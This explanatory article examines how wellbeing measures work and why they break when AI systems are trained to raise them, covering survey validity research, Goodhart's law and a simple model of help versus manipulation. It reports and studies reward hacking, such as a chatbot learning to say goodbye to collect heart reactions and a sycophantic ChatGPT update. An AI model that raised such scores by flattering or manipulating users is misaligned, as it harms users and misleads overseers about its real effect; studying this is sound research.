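# Which measures of human wellbeing hold up when AI systems optimize them

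## What does it mean to measure wellbeing, and to optimize the measure?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. It can't be measured directly, so researchers ask people about their lives, watch their faces or record what they do, and treat the resulting number as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for wellbeing. National statistical offices have used such numbers for years to see which groups are doing badly and whether things are improving. Developers of AI systems use similar numbers as targets that a system learns to raise, but a number that is useful for monitoring a population may be a poor target.

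Suppose a company's chat assistant ends some conversations by asking users, "How do you feel now, from 0 to 10?" The company trains the assistant to raise these ratings, and three months later the average has gone from 6 to 7.

The average score may have risen because users' lives improved, for example because they slept better or patched up a quarrel. Or only their mood at the moment of asking may have improved, because the assistant learned to end with a compliment that made them feel better for five minutes but didn't affect the rest of their day. Users may also have felt no different and simply answered more kindly, the way a diner tells a friendly waiter that the soup was fine. Or unhappy users may have left. If 80 out of 100 users answer 7 and 20 answer 2, the average is 6. If those 20 stop using the product, the average rises to 7 even though nobody's answer has changed.

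The company sees the same figure in every case. The real gain is the part of the score's rise that comes from changes in wellbeing, and the false gain is the rest. The two can have opposite signs. If the assistant makes users' lives worse by the equivalent of 0.3 points while the average score rises by 1, the real gain is -0.3 and the false gain is 1.3. The more false gain a measure allows, the more manipulable it is.

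In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment with simulated users. They trained a small language model at the Chinese company Tencent to cheer people up. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played a person with a given persona, background, goal and hidden intention. After each reply, it updated a score from 0 to 100 for how the person felt, and the final score was the reward. On a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user, the small model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The average rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, when the conversations were small talk rather than the emotional troubles it had trained on.

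A simulated user has no life outside the conversation that could go better, so the result shows how far training can move a score for feelings, but not what would happen to people. The set-up is also stricter than real life in one respect. When a simulated user's score falls to zero, the conversation ends and the zero counts against the model, whereas a real user who walks away may leave no answer.

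### What wellbeing might consist of

Telling a real gain in wellbeing from a false one requires a view of what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into three groups. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some goods, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better and are not merely pleasant experiences or satisfied desires.

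The standard test case is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, and you would never know you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. A desire theorist can explain this by saying that you wanted to write the novel, and the machine gives you only the experience of writing it. Hedonists can reply that the intuition against the machine is unreliable, and the encyclopedia warns against dismissing them quickly.

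The dispute becomes practical once an AI assistant is involved. A user might write a poor novel, hear repeatedly from an assistant that it is brilliant, and be delighted for years, saying so whenever anyone asks. A hedonist would count this as a real and possibly large gain in wellbeing, while a desire theorist would consider the gain mostly illusory, because the user wanted to write a good book and has not.

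Desire theories have a different problem, which Derek Parfit illustrated with an imagined addiction. A drug is free, never runs out and gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and going without it causes suffering. If fulfilling more desires makes a life better, taking up the drug would seem to improve it. An AI assistant that made people want to open it every morning would also create desires and then fulfil them, and return visits would rise. A desire theory can avoid this result by giving priority to people's desires about their life as a whole, so that someone who would rather not be an addict is no better off for the daily dose. On that version of the theory, asking people about their life as a whole measures wellbeing better than counting return visits, which is a weak proxy.

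Behavior came to be treated as evidence of wellbeing partly because of economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, desire theories are now dominant because economists found pleasure and pain hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people's choices could reveal. A company reasons in much the same way when it takes a click as a sign of benefit.

A higher average score is not a gain under any theory of wellbeing if it rises only because users answer more generously or the unhappiest ones leave. For a hedonist, a five-minute lift in mood is a real but small gain, because a pleasure's value depends partly on how long it lasts. The theories differ on flattery, dependence and contentment based on false beliefs, all of which a chat assistant is unusually well placed to supply.

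### Three families of measure

Survey statisticians mostly leave the philosophy open and measure subjective wellbeing, meaning how people judge and feel about their own lives. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, issues guidelines on this for national statistical offices. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides subjective wellbeing into three components. Life evaluation is a reflective judgment of one's life or some part of it. Affect is a person's feelings, usually at a particular time. Eudaimonia is broadly a sense that one's life has meaning, that what one does is worthwhile, and that one is competent, autonomous and growing. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as only one part of wellbeing, alongside such things as income, health, safety and social connections. By 2023, nearly nine in ten OECD countries were asking about life satisfaction in national household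 surveys.

Those data are self-reports, the first family of measure. The main question in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). For meaning, respondents rate how worthwhile the things they do in life are. For affect, they rate how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday. Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against using the affect questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

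The WHO-5, a questionnaire from a 1998 World Health Organization project, covers a longer period, the past two weeks. Its five statements include "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". Each answer scores from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and the total is multiplied by four to give a score out of 100. Someone who answers "more than half the time" to every statement scores 60. A score below 50 counts as low positive mental health.

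The measures with the shortest time frame use repeated phone prompts. A participant's phone buzzes several times a day, they report how they feel right then, and the researcher averages the answers over days or weeks. Time-use diaries collect similar reports on paper. For each activity of the day, people answer "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" on a scale from −3 to +3. The OECD calls affect data from such diaries the gold standard for directly experienced emotion in population surveys.

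The company's "How do you feel now?" looks like one of these prompts, but the company chooses to ask it just after the assistant has talked with the user. A researcher can leave the timing to chance or cover the whole day. The OECD recommends putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions likely to stir strong emotions. An assistant that asks at the end of a long talk about the user's divorce goes against both recommendations.

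The second family of measures is facial affect. A camera films the face and software scores the expression, for instance by how far the corners of the mouth rise in a smile. The advantage is that nobody has to stop and answer questions. But at best this captures affect, and it is a poor way to learn how someone judges their life as a whole.

The third family of measures is behavior. The OECD cites research in which job dissatisfaction predicts quitting and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce, so behavior is some evidence of how people's lives are going. AI companies rarely see such major decisions. They see engagement, the recorded use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down clicks and time spent as marks of success, but the company does track whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly,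 because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Returning doesn't establish that a product improves someone's life, however, since Parfit's drug user also goes back to his drug every morning.

Some newer scores do not measure people at all. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten AI models and had another model judge the replies against 809 metrics of good and bad conduct. Most human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That supports the judge's ratings of conduct, but simulated conversations cannot show whether people who talk to a higher-ranked model end up better off.

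Researchers have tests for the validity of these numbers, meaning how well each one tracks wellbeing. They developed those tests mainly for surveys and studies in which nobody was trying to raise the score.

### How a score comes to steer an AI system

Developers shape much of an assistant's behavior by training it on a score rather than writing rules for every reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. (Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good grounds.) The model writes responses to a prompt, and reward signals rate each one. The developer then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, and repeats the process many times. The procedure does not require the model to represent what the score was supposed to measure.

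The ratings often start with people. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which raters compare candidate responses and indicate which they prefer. People are too slow to rate every response in a training run, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on heart emojis. Users of the company's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The reward model learned from a million logged examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favored the one the reward model scored highest.

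Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were plentiful enough, easy to interpret, and correlated with return visits. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Hearts are therefore a proxy for satisfaction, and the statistical evidence for using them is their correlation with another proxy, return visits. No one asked users how their lives were going. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to optimize users' true satisfaction.

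Their experiment also clearly shows the effects of optimization pressure, which is how hard a system searches for actions that raise a score. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle setting and by 28% at the highest. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% at the middle setting and 2.8% at the highest. Users tend to leave a heart when they sign off, so training had rewarded the farewell along with whatever the user liked about the conversation. Any hearts won by hurrying users into ending the conversation were false gain under any theory of wellbeing. Economists call this general danger Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes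 a target.

A score can affect how a system behaves even if it isn't used in training. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and keeps the version that scores higher. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many versions of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model and tested a handful on users. People preferred one version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released that version even though staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it felt off, then withdrew it within days.

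Random assignment lets a company conclude that the new version caused the higher score. But from random assignment alone, the company can't tell whether the score rose because people were better off, in a better mood, or more polite, or because dissatisfied people had stopped answering.

Recommendation algorithms, which choose the next post or video, run a similar loop much faster. The system estimates how likely a particular user is to click on, watch or like each candidate, puts the most likely ones at the top, records what the user does and learns from it. Clicks, views and likes are noisy proxies for preference, as Han and colleagues note, but platforms can collect enormous numbers of them without paying anyone to label them.

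Proxies are used largely because they are quick and easy to measure. The outcomes that matter for wellbeing are observed days or weeks later, if at all, and Anderson and colleagues argue that training drifts toward whatever signal is dense and available. They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply, that the other person is probably just busy, may be reasonable on any given evening, and a rater would prefer it. But over several weeks, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and raters who judge one reply at a time won't see that delay.

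## How do researchers check that a wellbeing measure works?

Researchers can't check a wellbeing measure against a known standard, as you can check a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, describe answers such as "8 out of 10" as made-up numbers, because feelings have no unit of measurement. Researchers instead test whether the answers follow the patterns they would expect if the measure tracked wellbeing. The answers should be about the same if people are asked again soon. They should agree with other measures of the same thing and differ from measures of other things. They should also fall when something bad happens to people and help predict what those people do next.

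### Reliability is not enough

Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing in nearly the same way, such as asking the same people the same question two weeks apart. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 when the two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. Validity requires more than reliability, and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes the evidence for it as agreement between attempts to measure the same thing by very different methods.

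A measure can give consistent results on a retest and still measure the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1937 study that used animals' running in an activity wheel to measure both hunger and thirst. Both sets of scores were consistent on retest, with correlations of 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst. But the hunger scores also correlated with the thirst scores at 0.87, so they carried little information about hunger in particular and probably reflected mostly how much each animal tended to run.

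How stable a wellbeing measure should be depends on what it measures. A life evaluation should hold steady over an uneventful fortnight, but a mood rating that never changed between Monday morning and Friday evening would be useless. Some stability also comes from habit, since a person who likes high numbers will tend to give them each time they are asked. Some instability comes from the survey itself, because question order and passing mood can change answers.

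### Separating a trait from the method

Campbell and Fiske argue that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Someone's answer about life satisfaction depends on how satisfied they are, but also on how they use 0–10 scales and how they like to present themselves. To separate the two effects, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations among the scores in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

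Suppose researchers measure satisfaction and calmness in a group of people, first by asking each person and then by asking one of their close friends. The numbers below are invented, and those in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Satisfaction, own answer | Calmness, own answer | Satisfaction, friend's rating | Calmness, friend's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, own answer | (0.80) | | | |
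| Calmness, own answer | 0.50 | (0.75) | | |
| Satisfaction, friend's rating | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.70) | |
| Calmness, friend's rating | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | (0.70) |

People's own answers correlate with their friends' ratings at 0.45 for satisfaction and 0.40 for calmness. Agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait is called convergent validity. Both correlations are also higher than the 0.20 and 0.15 in the table, which compare people's own answers about one trait with their friends' ratings of the other. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of other things.

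Campbell and Fiske also want two methods to agree about one trait more than two traits agree within one method. The invented table fails here. People's own answers about satisfaction and calmness correlate at 0.50, which is higher than the 0.45 between their own and their friends' ratings of satisfaction. Satisfied people may really be calmer, but that can't easily explain the whole 0.50, because the correlation between the traits drops to 0.15 or 0.20 once the method changes. The difference of about 0.3 is a rough estimate of what the shared method adds. (With three or more traits, researchers also check that the traits are related in the same pattern whichever method they use.)

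Results from real data are often worse. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyze, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings were quite reliable, at 0.74 to 0.89. But their courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with their honesty ratings and at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. For each trait, the correlation between the two methods was no higher than 0.16. The halo effect is a likely reason, since children who liked a classmate may have rated that classmate highly on everything.

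If a company asks about satisfaction, calm and meaning in the same chat window, a correlation between the answers is only weak evidence that the questions are valid. Evidence from an independent source is stronger. Kaiser and Oswald cite earlier work in which US states' adjusted life-satisfaction ranking correlated with a ranking based on objective data, and in which broader smiles were associated with higher wellbeing scores about two years later.

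### Life events and later decisions

If a measure tracks wellbeing, it should be lower among people who have had something bad happen to them. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, re-ran the regressions in 72 economics papers on life satisfaction and happiness. In the nine that included both unemployment and household income, unemployment was associated with a drop in wellbeing of about 0.39 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation is 2 points on a 0–10 scale, that is roughly 0.8 points. Other papers in the collection found lower reported wellbeing after widowhood, physical violence or a fall into poverty.

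This test has two weaknesses. Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, in which case the 0.39 overstates the effect of unemployment. Researchers also have to know in advance that an event is bad for people, which is easy for violence and harder for retirement or a new baby.

Kaiser and Oswald's own test avoids the second problem by using people's actions as evidence of what they wanted to get away from. The data came from yearly surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany (1984–2018), the United Kingdom (1996–2020) and Australia (2001–2020), with about 700,000 observations. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their housing, job, health and partner (or, in Germany, family life), mostly on a scale of 0 to 10 or 1 to 7. Only about 2% of answers were missing, which suggests that people found the questions easy enough to answer. Kaiser and Oswald then checked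 who had taken a "get-me-out-of-here" action by the following year, their term for moving home, changing jobs, separating from a partner or being in hospital.

They first compared two models for predicting each action. One used only the satisfaction number, and the other used a set of economic and social facts, including household income, employment status, education, marital status, number of children and region. The table shows the share of variation each model explained (adjusted R²), with satisfaction before the slash and the economic and social facts after it.

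| Action by the following year | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved home | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separated from partner | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changed jobs | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Was in hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

A single answer on a made-up wellbeing scale predicts people's actions about as well as a set of facts about their circumstances. The single answer does better in nine of the twelve comparisons, mostly by small margins. Both models also adjust for age, survey year and each person's average tendency to act, so those adjustments may account for much of the variation the models explain. The single answer has its clearest advantage in predicting British job changes, and two of its three losses are for hospital visits. A doctor or relative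 may decide whether someone goes to hospital, and neither model included objective measures of health.

Kaiser and Oswald then plotted the chance of each action against the satisfaction number from the year before. In all four areas of life and all three countries, the chance fell as satisfaction rose. The decline was close to a straight line, so a step from 4 to 5 went with roughly the same drop as a step from 7 to 8. The lines bend a little, most visibly for British couples separating, but fitting curves explained little more. The pattern barely changed when they compared people with their own averages and adjusted for income, marriage and children, so some people's habit of giving high numbers can't explain it.

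These results would be unlikely if the answers were noise or mere politeness. The near-straight line is weaker evidence that each step on the scale stands for the same difference in feeling, because it supports that conclusion only if the chance of leaving also changes evenly with how people really feel. If steps at the bottom of the scale stand for bigger differences in feeling than steps at the top, and very unhappy people are less sensitive to a further drop than moderately unhappy people, the two distortions could cancel and leave a straight line.

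Kaiser and Oswald also did not test the question that governments and the OECD rely on most, which asks about life as a whole. People who are less satisfied with a job are more likely to leave it, but people whose lives are going moderately badly have no equivalent way to leave. The strictest comparisons measure each person against their own average, so they don't show whether one person's 7 means the same as another's. All three countries in the study are also rich.

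### Can ordered answers rank two groups?

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, object to averaging survey answers about happiness. The answers can be ranked, but an average depends on the distances between them, which researchers don't know.

Consider two hypothetical towns of 100 people each. In Town A, 20 people say they are "not too happy", 50 "pretty happy" and 30 "very happy". In Town B, the numbers are 10, 75 and 15. If the answers score 1, 2 and 3, Town A is happier, with an average of 2.10 against 2.05. But if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as big as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", the answers should score 1, 3 and 4. Town B is then happier, at 2.95 against 2.90, even though nobody has changed their answer. Town A has more people at both ends of the scale, so the ranking depends on the relative size of the two steps.

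People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) give the condition for ranking two groups on a three-answer scale without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Group A is certain to be happier on average only if nobody in A picks the lowest answer, nobody in B picks the highest, and the share of A picking the highest is at least the share of B picking the middle one. A then ranks higher even if everyone in A is barely happy enough for the answer they gave and everyone in B is almost happy enough for the next one up. Bond and Lang checked nine well-known findings, on subjects such as age, marriage, disability and national income, and no comparison met the condition.

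Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. But if the groups' curves differ in spread as well as average, a different scale can reverse the ranking. Suppose happiness h has mean μ and variance σ² in a group. Replacing h with e^(ch), for some positive number c, keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The group's average becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), which increases with the variance. If group 1 has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.0, and group 2 has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.2, group 2 has the higher average when c exceeds 1. At c = 1, the rescaled distribution is still less lopsided than that of US incomes, one of Bond and Lang's reference points. They rejected equal spread in every case they tested, and for each of the nine findings, they found a scale that reversed it.

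### How evenly do people use the scale?

Researchers who replied mostly accept the mathematics and examine how strange a scale has to be to reverse a result. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) show in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that changing the scores attached to the answers can reverse a result only if the factor under study pushes people up in one part of the scale and down in another. For example, if a rise in income increases the share of people above every cut-off on the scale, no rescoring can make its effect negative.

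One of Bond and Lang's nine findings is that Americans did not become happier on average as national income grew. As income rose, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell, so the change in average happiness depends on how the answers are scored. Kaiser and Vendrik calculate that average happiness rises with income if the step from "not too happy" to the middle answer is more than 2.11 times the step from the middle answer to "very happy". They consider that ratio perhaps plausible, but no rescoring produced a statistically significant positive effect of income. Bond and Lang did find a significant positive effect when they let happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik object that the survey data do not record such variation.

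Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,268 people in Britain to find out how people use the scale. They measured how uneven the steps between its numbers are with an index that runs from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. (The index is the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value.) In one experiment, half the respondents got the usual life-satisfaction question, and the other half got the same question with an instruction to treat every step as equal. Comparing the two sets of answers gave an index of 0.105. Respondents also rated how tall and how heavy they were from 0 to 10 and later reported their actual height and weight, which gave an index of 0.111 for height and 0.151 for weight. They also used sliders to show how far apart they thought the numbers were. The average index from the sliders was 0.105, and 42% said their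 steps were equal.

The methods give different results for where on the scale the steps are bigger, and each has a weakness. For example, people may not use a scale for weight the way they use one for life satisfaction. But all the methods show only mild unevenness, and Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values up to 0.15 on this index as plausible. The two-town ranking flips at 0.20 and the American income result at about 0.36, so both would look safe by that standard. However, the experiments used eleven-point scales, and Kaiser and Vendrik report that people seem to use three-answer scales less evenly.

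Kaiser and Lepinteur then applied these limits to published results from the 72 wellbeing papers and from 14 economics papers on attitudes such as trust and willingness to take risks. If rescoring only has to preserve the order of answers, some rescoring can reverse the sign of about 60% of the wellbeing estimates. With plausible rescoring the figure is 18%, and it is close to zero among the main results that were significant at the 5% level. In an updated version of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) raised the 18% figure to about 25%. Borderline findings are weak in both versions. In the 2025 analysis, about 87% of main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under some mild rescoring.

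The relative sizes of effects are much less certain. In ordinary regressions that compare different people, the effect of unemployment was on average −2.37 times the effect of one unit of log income. Taken as cause and effect, that means an unemployed person would need almost 11 times the income to be as satisfied as before. Plausible rescoring moves the ratio between −1.32 and −3.29, or from about 4 to 27 times the income. Governments need this kind of ratio when they put a money value on wellbeing. A company can use a life-satisfaction survey to conclude with fair confidence that one version of its product left people more satisfied than another, but it has much weaker grounds for saying that the gain was twice as large as the gain from some other change.

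### Is one person's 7 another person's 5?

All of this assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, dropped that assumption and measured differences in scale use with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. In one, respondents rate how dark circles are from 0 to 100. Since everyone sees the same circles, differences in the ratings should mostly reflect how people use the scale.

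Say Ana rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, and Ben rates them 50, 60 and 70. Each of Ben's ratings is 35 plus half of Ana's, so his numbers start higher and cover less of the scale. Benjamin and colleagues call these two adjustments a shifter and a stretcher. If Ben then rates his life satisfaction at 75, Ana would rate the same feeling at 80. A few calibration questions give only a noisy and biased correction for any one person, so Benjamin and colleagues instead correct group statistics, such as averages and correlations.

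Among 3,358 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, people who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own wellbeing highly. Correcting for scale use and random error cut the variance in wellbeing between people by more than half, so much of the apparent inequality in wellbeing came from how people answered rather than from their lives. When the researchers retested people after a median of seven weeks, about half of the variance in the shifter and nearly 90% of that in the stretcher had persisted. Such persistent habits can inflate a retest correlation.

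The correction had less effect on the conclusions researchers usually draw. Life satisfaction's relationships with demographic characteristics barely changed, though several of anxiety's did. Benjamin and colleagues explain that people differ less in how they use the scale near the average life-satisfaction score than near the average anxiety score. They also checked the method against facts by asking people to rate their own height from 0 to 100. After correction, these ratings matched people's height in real units more closely.

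Two researchers evaluated the paper for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). Caspar Kaiser, co-author of several of the papers above, called it "a major methodological innovation", and Alberto Prati called it "an extraordinary paper". Prati worries mainly about the number of questions. The main analysis used 18 calibration questions, while a large survey might have room for two or three, and nobody yet knows how well so few would work. Kaiser wants results from outside the United States and from traditional surveys. He also notes that people probably see the darkness of a circle alike but may not rate circles the way they rate their lives. With questions about wellbeing, people are more likely to use the scale as they do for their own lives, but may differ in how they see what they are rating.

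In *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Kaiser (2026) considers the small effect on regression results good news for the field if it holds up more widely. He also asks what happens when people receive an intervention. Researchers often handle differences in scale use by following the same people over time, so that each person's habits cancel out. If the intervention changes those habits, they no longer cancel out, and the change can be mistaken for a change in wellbeing.

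### What official statisticians do

National statistical offices have largely accepted the measures. In an annex to its 2025 guidelines, the OECD cites Kaiser and Oswald and Benjamin and colleagues in response to Bond and Lang. It describes a research consensus that the data are meaningful for policy. This conclusion seems right about the direction of well-established effects, but it seems to overstate how well the data show their relative sizes.

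The OECD's core module, the short set of questions it wants in as many household surveys as possible, now covers life satisfaction, how worthwhile people find the things they do, and pain over the past week. The pain question replaced three about feeling happy, worried or depressed yesterday. The OECD still considers those three valid, but they need large samples and it wanted a shorter module. It chose pain partly because questions about feelings over a period as long as a week start to overlap with mental health screening, and pain doesn't appear in the most common screening questionnaires. That reason fits Campbell and Fiske's requirement that a measure be distinct from measures of other things. The OECD does not treat pain as a summary of affect. Much of the testing behind the question took place in clinics, so the OECD advises statistical offices to check whether people elsewhere take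 "pain" to include mental pain.

The evidence for these measures is mostly correlations among people whom no system was trying to influence. Some studies used natural experiments, but nobody had picked those events for their effect on a survey score. In Kaiser and Oswald's data, a tenant's rating of her flat and her decision to stay both depended on how she liked the flat. The organizations that ran the surveys gained nothing from a higher rating, and nobody had learned what to tell her to get one.

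## Why can a valid measure fail once a system optimizes it?

A measure can pass all these tests and still fail once a system searches for ways to raise it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the problem formally. Even if a measure M and true wellbeing V rise and fall together in some population, the action with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V. The correlation describes what happened to the people in that population, while an optimizer compares the consequences of different actions, including many that those people never experienced.

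### Two laws from the 1970s

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the best-known version of this problem in a paper on British monetary policy, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in the volumes from a July 1975 conference in Sydney. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, about a measure becoming a target, came two decades later, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it famous.

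Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which developed a paper first presented in 1974, a year before the Sydney conference. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes further than Goodhart. If an assistant wins high mood ratings by flattering people, the company gets a misleading number, and the users may also get worse advice than if nobody had collected ratings.

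Both laws describe a tendency, but neither specifies when a measure will fail or how badly. That depends on what breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often operate together. They call the simplest one regressional. If a score is the true value plus noise, picking the highest score also picks favorable noise. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of its assistant, each on a small group of users. The versions' true effects on wellbeing have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If both follow bell curves, the expected true effect is a fifth of the measured one, because 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2. A winner that scores 0.5 points above average is actually about 0.1 points better.

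That is disappointing but harmless, since the top scorer is still the best bet. The danger grows when some options have much noisier scores than others. Arbital's explainer *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. Picking the highest estimate means choosing a losing action about nine times in ten. A company runs the same risk if it compares versions tested on 5,000 users with versions tested on 50.

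Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a measure outside the range where anyone checked it. People who get more reassurance from their friends may well be happier, but a survey is unlikely to include anyone who gets it 50 times a day. Sometimes the relationship between the measure and wellbeing was a good approximation only in the middle of the range. Sometimes it changes at a boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A 0–10 scale has such a boundary at 10. A user who already answers 10 can't report an improvement, so a system trained on the answers gains nothing by helping that user further. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. High scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then leads to unusual outputs that were rare in the scoring model's training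 data, and superficial features dominate the scores of these outputs.

The third mechanism is causal. Happy people tend to write cheerful messages, so software could score cheerfulness as a sign of wellbeing. But an assistant that steers every conversation toward pets and holidays will make the messages more cheerful without making anyone's life better. An app could also raise its users' ratings by presetting the answer slider at 9. Causal failure can also follow from a real improvement. If an assistant gets all its users to sleep well, their wellbeing and their ratings may both rise, but sleep will no longer explain why some users give higher ratings than others. The remaining differences will depend more on things like how each person uses the rating scale, so the ratings will be a poorer guide to what would help next.

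Adversarial failure involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. Suppose a regulator requires companion apps to keep their users' average WHO-5 score above 60. A developer could comply by sending the questionnaire only to people who have opened the app every day that week. The questionnaire would still be as valid for each person who answers it, but the average would mislead the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras.

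An AI system can produce any of these failures without bad intentions. As Arbital explains, a neutral search for high scores tends to find the cases where the score most overstates what it is meant to measure.

### Real help against manipulation

A small model shows what decides how much of a score's rise is real. Suppose a system can put effort into real help, w, and into manipulation, s. Each unit of help adds 1 to a person's wellbeing and a points to the score. Each unit of manipulation adds b points to the score. Effort gets more expensive the more the system uses, so training favors the choice that maximizes

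a·w + b·s − (w² + s²)/2.

The best amount of help is w = a, where one more unit adds as much to the score as it costs. By the same reasoning, s = b.

Suppose each unit of help raises the score by a = 1 point and each unit of manipulation raises it by b = 3 points. The system then chooses one unit of help and three of manipulation. The score rises by 1×1 + 3×3 = 10 points, 1 real and 9 false. Manipulation is three times as effective per unit as help, but it produces nine times as much of the rise because the system also uses three times as much of it.

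People are still better off by 1 in this case, because the manipulation wastes effort but hurts nobody. Now suppose each unit of manipulation also lowers wellbeing by c, and that b is its net effect on the score, including that harm. Wellbeing then changes by 1 − 3c, which is negative when c exceeds 1/3. At c = 0.5, wellbeing falls by 0.5 while the score still rises by 10, so the false gain is 10.5.

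What matters is the cost of manipulation relative to the cost of help. If manipulation became nine times as expensive, the system would choose only a third of a unit, and the false gain would fall from 9 points to 1. A survey of people whom nobody is manipulating can't reveal any of this. In such a survey s is zero for everyone, so b has no effect on the data. Two questionnaires could correlate equally well with wellbeing, with b at 3 for one and 0.1 for the other. Under optimization, 90% of the first one's rise would be false, and about 1% of the second one's. To find b, somebody has to try to raise the score without helping anyone and see how far it goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise concludes that a proxy needs validation under the pressures and interventions it will guide. (With several measures at once, the answer also depends on whether one trick raises them all.)

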